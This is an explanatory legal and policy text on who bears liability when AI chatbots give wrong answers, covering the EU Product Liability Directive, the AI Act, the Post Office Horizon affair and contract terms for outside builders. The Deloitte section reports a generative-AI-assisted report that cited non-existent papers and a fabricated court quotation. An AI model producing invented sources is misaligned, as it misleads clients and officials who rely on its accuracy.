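The new rules cover products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products, but a substantial modification after that date, such as a major update, can bring an older system under the new rules. Software is now expressly a product, whether it runs on the customer's own computer or online. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, name AI systems specifically. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplied it in the course of business.

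Several companies can be liable at once. The main one is the manufacturer, which includes a company that has a product designed for it or sells one under its own name. A company that makes a defective component is liable too, so a model's developer may be liable for a chatbot built on its model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and in some cases against other companies in the supply chain. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it back into use also counts as a manufacturer.

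The directive also covers the specification and modification disputes described above. A component maker isn't liable if the defect resulted from the design of the whole product or from the manufacturer's instructions. Someone who modifies a product isn't liable if the defect lay in a part that the modification didn't affect. A manufacturer can also argue that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may limit this defence. It can't avoid liability by blaming the defect on a later update that was under its control.

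A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider, among other things, how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and whether it keeps learning after release. A claimant would find a defect hard to prove without the manufacturer's records. So if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court must be able to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also order the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.

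The court must presume that the product was defective if

- the company fails to disclose the evidence,
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

When the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. In technically complex cases, if proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must also presume a defect, or the causal link, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

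For chatbots that give advice, the main limit is the kind of loss the directive covers.

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Purely financial loss |
| Damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for work | Damage to the defective product itself |
| Destroyed or corrupted data, unless used for professional purposes | Discrimination or loss of privacy by itself |

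Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company that acted on a false AI report can't use it. The directive also wouldn't cover Moffatt's overpriced tickets or the job applications in *Mobley*.

Another difficulty is that, according to the recitals, information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice applied a similar idea under the old directive in 2021, in a case about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A company could argue that a chatbot's answer is likewise only information. The customer could reply that the defect lies in the software, which is a product and will give other people wrong answers too. The customer's argument seems better, because the newspaper printed fixed advice while the chatbot generates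 its answers, but the courts will have to decide.

A directive normally binds private companies only through national law, which all 27 member states must adapt by 9 December 2026. The German government's bill was still a draft when *Künstliche Intelligenz trifft Medical Device Regulation* (van Hövell, 2026) listed it as a topic for a talk on 23 June. If a state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a customer can't simply enforce the directive against an insurer. A company with customers in several states therefore has to check each one's law. EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, lists the national laws that states have notified.

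### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act mostly covers what companies owe regulators and doesn't give an injured person a general right to compensation. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software that filters job applications, helps authorities decide on public benefits, or assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance. A chatbot that answers questions about home insurance isn't on the high-risk list.

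Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, so that people can later identify risks and monitor how it works. The provider (the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name) and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs do not have to include everything an investigator would want in a trace, such as the full text of each retrieved document. Logs kept for only six months would also have been gone by the time the customer discovered in November that a letter from March was wrong.

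Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant. If it suspects a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider. Such oversight may still miss errors, but an employer that gives its reviewers no time or authority would have a weak case before a regulator.

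Article 25 can turn a customer into a provider, with all of a provider's duties. This happens when a company

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently,
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, or
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer that buys a general office assistant and configures it to rank job applicants, for example, becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then cooperate with the employer and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. Companies that supply components, including models, to the provider of a high-risk system must agree with that provider in writing on what information and technical access they will give.

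These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most of the listed uses. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

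The delay also affects compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, a breach of a mandatory safety rule can trigger a presumption that a product was defective. But for nearly a year after the directive's new rules begin, most claimants won't be able to rely on a breach of the AI Act's high-risk duties to trigger it.

### A wrong answer about the heating

Suppose an insurer in an EU member state offers a chatbot under its own name from January 2027. A contractor built it on another company's model. A customer who is leaving for a week in frosty weather asks whether she may turn off the heating. Her policy requires her to leave it on, but the chatbot says she may turn it off. The pipes freeze and burst, ruining €8,000 worth of floors and furniture and a €1,500 computer that she uses only for work. The insurer refuses to pay because she broke the heating condition.

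She would claim first against the insurer, under her contract and the national law on misleading statements. Neither *Moffatt* nor the Hamm ruling binds a court on this claim, but both suggest that blaming the chatbot or the contractor would do little to help the insurer. In many countries, the insurer would also struggle to enforce a condition after telling her she could ignore it. If she succeeds, she could recover the whole €9,500. She should save the conversation, since Moffatt's screenshot was central evidence.

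Under the Product Liability Directive, she could claim the €8,000 but nothing for the computer, because she uses it exclusively for work. She could sue the contractor as manufacturer, the insurer because it had the chatbot built and offers it under its own name, and the developer if the model itself was defective. They would argue that the answer was only information, and that an insurer's chatbot isn't meant to keep pipes from freezing. She would reply that it is foreseeable that people will ask an insurer how to protect their homes.

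She could ask the court to order disclosure of the trace, including the system prompt and the documents the chatbot retrieved. If the companies refused, the court would have to presume a defect. It's less clear what would happen if they had already deleted the trace in good faith, because the duty covers evidence that a company still has. She could also ask for replays. If the chatbot gave the same wrong answer in 12 of 20 runs, that would be good evidence that a defect was likely, even if nobody could explain why the chatbot gave that answer.

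If the wrong answer had only made her overpay for a policy, she would have to rely on national law alone, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

Since the insurer's chatbot isn't high-risk, the AI Act doesn't require logs or human oversight for it. The Act does require that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Consumer associations and insurance supervisors may still object to misleading answers, as the association did in Hamm.

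How the companies divide the cost depends on what caused the error. If several are liable under the directive, the customer can demand the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the others. The table shows the likely division, which a contract may change with a cap or an indemnity.

| What the investigators find | Who probably bears the cost |
|---|---|
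| The insurer supplied an old booklet without the heating condition | The insurer |
| The contractor's search retrieved the wrong policy | The contractor |
| The insurer insisted on a prompt that forbids "I don't know" | The insurer, though the contractor may share the cost if it gave no warning |
| The model often misreads the right policy, in the contractor's tests too | The contractor, for releasing it, and possibly the developer |
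| Nobody can tell | Whoever the customer sued, unless the contract provides otherwise |

The last row gives every party a reason to keep its own records. A contractor that can't show which booklet its system retrieved may be unable to prove that the insurer supplied the wrong one.

### Strict liability or fault

Lawyers call liability strict when a company must pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. Under fault-based liability, the injured person must show that the company did not take reasonable care. Claimants under the Product Liability Directive, which is usually described as strict, must still prove a defect, meaning that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. That level of safety is often close to what a careful manufacturer would provide.

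Supporters of strict liability argue that customers can't see inside the system, while companies can test it, change it and spread the cost of errors through their prices. They also argue that fault is hard to define when nobody has settled what careful testing of a chatbot involves. Economists add an argument, which Steven Shavell set out in 1980, about how widely companies use a risky product. Suppose a chatbot causes €50,000 of harm a year, and testing would cost €10,000 and reduce the harm to €20,000. Both strict liability and a fault rule give the company a reason to test. But under a fault rule, a company that has tested pays nothing for the remaining €20,000. If the chatbot earns €15,000 a year after the cost of testing, the company will keep it running, although the harm is greater than the profit. Under strict liability, the company would lose €5,000 a year and have to improve or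 withdraw the chatbot.

Supporters of a fault rule can argue that strict liability may make a worthwhile chatbot unprofitable. If the chatbot in this example also saved customers waiting time worth €30,000, for which the company couldn't charge, its benefits would total €45,000 against harm of €20,000, but the company would still lose money under strict liability. A careful company may also resent paying as much per error as a careless one, though it would cause fewer errors. Small contractors may be unable to get insurance for harm they can't predict. If users were compensated for every wrong answer, they would have less reason to check answers, unless courts reduced payments to careless users.

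The case for strict liability is strongest for injuries and damaged homes, where the harm is serious and the customer could rarely have prevented it. It is weaker for purely financial losses, because one wrong answer can affect thousands of people and lead to claims far larger than anything the service could earn. The directive makes roughly this distinction. But a wrongly refused benefit can hurt a family more than a ruined carpet, so the kind of loss is an imperfect guide to how much protection someone needs.

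European lawmakers have considered going further. In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. In 2022 the Commission proposed a milder law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have kept the fault requirement but made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone who loses only money to a chatbot's mistake must therefore still rely on national rules on contract, negligence and consumer protection, which in many countries give them little right to see the trace.

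## What to require of an outside builder

An insurer that has compensated a customer for its chatbot's mistake may try to recover the money from the contractor that built the chatbot. The insurer has to show what went wrong, but the records it needs may be on the contractor's computers. Britain's Post Office Horizon affair, which involved ordinary accounting software rather than AI, is the best-known example of the harm that can follow when a supplier holds the evidence.

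### The Horizon affair

Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, built and ran Horizon for the Post Office, which introduced it in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most local branches, recorded their sales and payments in Horizon, which calculated how much cash they should have. When the cash fell short, the Post Office usually treated the difference as the subpostmaster's debt, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015.

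In all, 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. In the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that faults in Horizon could make a branch appear to have lost money when it hadn't, and that this had happened many times. He found the version in use until about 2010 not remotely robust, and its successor better but still faulty. Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's data from their own offices without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. An appendix, the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the faults and the years they occurred.

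Much of the evidence was in Fujitsu's Known Error Log, where its engineers described faults and how to deal with them. Subpostmasters who suspected the software could not see the log. Even the Post Office had to ask Fujitsu for detailed audit data, and its contract limited how many requests it could make each year without paying extra. At the trial, some of the most useful evidence came from people who had worked on the system at Fujitsu. One of them, the chief architect on the Post Office account, was a main witness for the Post Office. Computer Weekly reports that he damaged its case so badly that its own lawyers attacked his accuracy.

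The Post Office knew about some of the faults, however. One made a branch's accounts appear to balance when they did not. Notes of a 2010 meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff, later used as evidence in the case, included a warning that news of this fault could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. In July 2025, the public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams found in the first volume of its report that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the older version could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that its data was always accurate. Parliament had passed a law in May 2024 overturning around 900 convictions, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals*.

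Better access to Fujitsu's records would have made it harder for the Post Office to claim ignorance, but it would not have helped the accused unless the Post Office had passed on what it found. A contract between a deployer and a builder can't solve that problem, because the person harmed is not a party to it.

### The presumption that computers work

English law made the subpostmasters' position worse. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Post Office argued for a change when the Law Commission, which reviews English law, consulted on the rule. The commission recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament's repeal took effect in 2000. The courts then went back to presuming that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it was not. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a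 digital age* explains that this freed the Post Office from having to prove that Horizon was reliable. The accused had to challenge its reliability instead, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that the party with this burden is often the one least familiar with the technology.

The government asked for views on the presumption in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In the House of Lords, Baroness Chakrabarti then proposed abolishing it. Under her amendment, if someone reasonably challenged computer evidence, the court could admit it only once satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026 because the minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. In the transcript, Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot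 relayed the minister's account that France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. Arbuthnot remarked that criminal courts there had not ground to a halt.

The committee that writes the rules was more cautious. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that it discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The concern is reasonable because courts deal with phone records and bank statements every day, but Chakrabarti's amendment would not have required proof where nobody challenged the evidence. The committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers from the debate. These changes are meant to make people comply with existing conditions for admitting such evidence, and would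 not abolish the presumption. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, don't change the relevant part of the rules, so the presumption still stands.

Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how someone harmed by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system, mentioning AI hallucinations in particular (Parallel Parliament). The presumption is a poor fit for language models, because a model can work exactly as built and still produce false text.

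### What the deployer should hold

A deployer that wants to investigate an error without relying on the builder needs its own copies of the following:

- the source code of the software around the model, including the search and the connections to other programs, with instructions for installing it
- every version of the system prompt, with its date, its author and the reason for each change
- the exact version of each model and the settings, with the dates when they were in use
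- the test sets, with the right answers and all past results
- the traces
- the documentation, including a list of known faults

The list of known faults should include those the contractor has found at other clients that use the same software. A subpostmaster who saw an unexplained loss could not know that other branches had seen them too. The deployer should also open the accounts with the model's developer and the hosting company in its own name. Otherwise, it may lose the traces and the running system when it dismisses the contractor.

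It should keep these records for a long time. The Post Office is still dealing with convictions that relied on Capture, an accounting program that branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish told the Lords that when he first raised Capture, the Post Office said it had no information about the system. Campaigners and former users had to piece together how it worked. By May 2026, the body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice had sent three convictions based on pre-Horizon software to the Court of Appeal and was looking at around 30 more. The Post Office is contesting the three appeals.

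The best way to check that the contractor has handed over everything is to have someone else set up the system on empty computers, using only what was handed over, and run the same test questions through the original and the copy. Looking through the files can't show whether they are complete. If the original gets 12 of 400 questions wrong and the copy gets 15 wrong, the difference could easily be chance. If the copy gets 40 wrong, something is almost certainly missing, such as a setting that an engineer typed into the server and never wrote down. The insurer should run this test before making the final payment, while the contractor still has a reason to look for the missing piece.

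### What the contractor cannot hand over

If the system uses a closed commercial model, the contractor can't supply the model's weights, its training data, or the records of how the developer's servers handled a request. The contractor may also see only a summary of the model's reasoning. Before signing, the insurer should ask for a written list of everything the contractor can't provide, so that it knows which errors neither of them will be able to trace.

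With an open model, the contractor can hand over the weights, and the insurer can keep the same version running for as long as it likes. This helps with investigations, but the insurer has to weigh that benefit against accuracy. An insurer that chose a model with twice the error rate because it was easier to investigate would probably serve its customers worse.

The contractor may also refuse to hand over code that it uses for other clients. A licence can usually resolve this commercial objection. The insurer needs the right to run, inspect and repair the code, or to have another firm do so, but not the right to sell it.

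### Terms that matter when something goes wrong

An **acceptance test** determines whether the customer has to accept and pay for the system. The contract should define what counts as an error, give the customer control of the sample, and set the passing result. Suppose the insurer wants no more than 3% of letters to be wrong, and the system passes if checkers find at most 12 errors in 400 letters. A system with a true error rate of 4% would still pass nearly one time in five. If the contractor could take the test three times without changing the system, the chance of passing at least once would be nearly half. The test can also be unfair to the contractor, because a system with a true rate of exactly 3% would fail about two times in five. A system would need a true rate of 2% to pass 94% of the time.

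A test result may no longer hold once the system changes, so the contractor should have to give **notice** before it alters the prompt, the model, the search or the settings. The insurer can then run its test set before the change is made. For an urgent repair, the contractor can give notice afterwards. The contract should also require a **fixed model version**. Developers generally sell dated versions whose weights stay the same until the developer retires them, sometimes with only a couple of months' notice. A fixed version doesn't prevent every unexpected change in behaviour, since none of the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints in spring 2026 altered the weights.

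For **audit and log access**, the insurer should be able to copy the traces itself, at any time and without a limit on requests. The contract should also oblige the contractor to **help with investigations** at a price fixed in advance, because after a serious error the contractor's engineers may be the only people who understand the system, and they may be reluctant to help. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires some of this. Banks and most insurers must have contracts that oblige technology suppliers to help after an incident, either free or at a price agreed beforehand. If the service supports a critical or important function, the customer must also have rights of access, inspection and audit. But the Act mainly covers failures and attacks that disrupt systems or damage data. A fluent letter that gives the wrong number of days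 may not count as an incident, so the insurer should have the contract define "incident" to include such errors.

A **liability cap** limits what the contractor must pay, often to one year's fees. If the insurer pays £120,000 a year and a fault in the search leads to 400 wrongly refused claims of £3,000 each, the loss is £1.2 million, and under such a cap the contractor would pay at most a tenth of it. An **indemnity** is a promise to cover the cost of certain claims by third parties. Large developers commonly indemnify business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but their standard terms disclaim any promise that the output is accurate. The insurer therefore has to check whether an indemnity covers claims from customers who received wrong answers, and whether the cap applies to it.

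With **escrow**, an independent firm holds a copy of the code and releases it to the customer if the contractor goes out of business or stops supporting the system. For an AI system, the deposit should also include the prompts, settings, test sets and search index, and the contractor should update it after every change. Escrow can't preserve a closed model, so if the model's developer has retired the version the contractor used, even a complete deposit won't reproduce the old system. An insurer that already holds everything on the list above and has tested a rebuild gains little from escrow.

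### What vendors accept, and why they want limits

*AI Deliverables and Liability*, by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that negotiates AI contracts, reports that the market hasn't settled on one approach. Vendors of standard AI products still commonly disclaim responsibility for the output and leave the customer responsible for how it is used. That position is becoming harder to defend when a vendor uses AI to do contracted work. For that work, sophisticated customers ask for accuracy standards, testing, human review at set points, and real remedies. Vendors avoid guaranteeing outcomes and want exceptions for the customer's inputs, changes and misuse. The article is based on the firm's impression from practice, not a count of signed contracts, so it doesn't show how often customers get these terms, though a small customer buying a standard product probably gets very few of them.

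Vendors argue for limits partly because they don't control what the client does, and partly because the losses could far exceed their profit. A contractor may build a financial model exactly as specified, but the client may then feed it bad data or skip the review it had agreed to carry out. If the insurer's contractor makes a profit of £12,000 a year on its £120,000 fee, the 400 wrong refusals would cost it a hundred years of profit from that client. It would have to charge much more, buy insurance or turn the work down. The insurer also wants the contractor to promise accuracy, which the model's developer won't promise the contractor.

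Morgan Lewis proposes placing each risk with the party best able to understand, control and reduce it. The vendor would be responsible for producing what the contract requires, including proper testing, whether people or AI did the work. The customer would be responsible for its own data and instructions, for changes it makes after delivery, and for decisions made without an agreed review. If AI-written code contained a security flaw at delivery, the vendor would be liable. If the customer then modified the code and used it without retesting, the customer would bear that risk. For ordinary defects, the vendor would first correct the work, and a general cap would limit its liability. Separate or higher caps could apply to risks such as data protection breaches.

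The idea is sensible, but the parties can apply it only if they can find out what caused the error. The table gives four common causes and the evidence for each.

| Cause | Party in control | Evidence that shows it | Who usually holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong source document | Deployer if it supplied the document, contractor if its search passed over the right one | Text and version of the retrieved document, record of who uploaded it | Contractor has the traces, deployer has the file history |
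| Contractor's prompt | Contractor, unless the deployer insisted on the wording | Dated history of the prompt, replays with the earlier version | Contractor |
| Developer's update | Developer, and the contractor if it could have fixed the version | Model versions in the traces, the same test set run before and after | Contractor, and only the developer for changes inside its servers |
| Skipped review | Deployer | Time of each approval, which version the reviewer approved, whether she opened the source | Deployer |

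In the second row, the contractor made the mistake and also holds the proof. If the insurer waits until a dispute to ask for the prompt's history, it has to trust that the history is complete, so it should receive a copy of each version when the contractor makes the change. The contractor has the same problem in the last row and can reasonably ask for the approval records.

The weak point of the proposal is the exception for a review that the buyer failed to perform. If the contract obliges the insurer to "verify all outputs", the contractor can argue that it is never liable, because the insurer should have caught any error that reaches a customer. Yet even careful reviewers miss many errors. The contract should therefore describe a review that staff can carry out, such as comparing each stated deadline with the policy, and should release the contractor only if the insurer skipped that review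 and the review would probably have caught the error. Otherwise the contractor should remain liable, because it produced the error.

The contractor and the insurer can also share control over an error. For example, if the contractor's prompt forbids the answer "I don't know" and the insurer's files contain an outdated booklet, replays may show that correcting either one prevents the error. The parties can agree beforehand to split such losses equally, which is crude but cheaper than disputing each one.

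### A partial refund in Australia

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations for a report containing AI errors. The report, written under a December 2024 contract worth about A$440,000, reviewed the system that automates penalties for jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune that it cited academic papers that do not exist and contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment about Robodebt, the automated scheme for recovering welfare debts.

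Deloitte admitted that it had used generative AI to help produce the report. Willison (2025), in *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI*, noted that a corrected version dated 26 September 2025 replaced the one of 4 July. The new version included an assurance, quoted by Region, that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. That may be true, since a review of this kind also relies on examining the system itself. But readers had reason to doubt it, because a finding based on an invented source needs other evidence.

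Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, a department spokesperson told CFO Dive. That is about 22% of the contract's original value. The refund lowered the price of the report, but it doesn't show what a client could recover if it acted on a false finding and lost money. Deloitte was responsible for the errors under Morgan Lewis's principle, because it chose how to do the work and could have looked up its own citations. The department could also have looked them up before accepting the report, which would take five hours per hundred references at three minutes each.

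### Bank supervisors on bought-in models

Banks have long bought models from vendors, for example to score loan applicants, and their regulators have long told them how to manage the risk. The main American guidance, from 2011, advised a bank to ask the vendor for evidence of how it had built and tested the model, to check the results against the bank's own data, and to plan for when the vendor stopped supporting the model. If the vendor kept the details secret, the bank was to rely more on testing the outputs.

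On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it (Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026)). The new guidance still covers vendors' products and how to validate them, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell calls its expectations for them streamlined. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026)). It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies said they would not criticise a bank for not complying, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). They may still criticise a bank if its poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law (KPMG, 2026).

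The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC, one of the three agencies, calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers how an American bank should validate a conventional credit-scoring model it buys, but not a chatbot that answers customers. The agencies plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI. A bank can still choose to apply the older method to a chatbot, but it can't complete all of it if a contractor built the chatbot on a closed model, because the contractor has no evidence of its own about how the developer trained that model.

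Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the largest banks, is stricter in its 2023 statement on model risk. It expects the banks covered by the statement to satisfy themselves that a bought-in model has been validated as strictly as their own models, and to validate their own use of it. The second requirement is more practical for a language model, because a bank can't inspect the developer's training but can count the wrong answers in a random sample of those its customers received.
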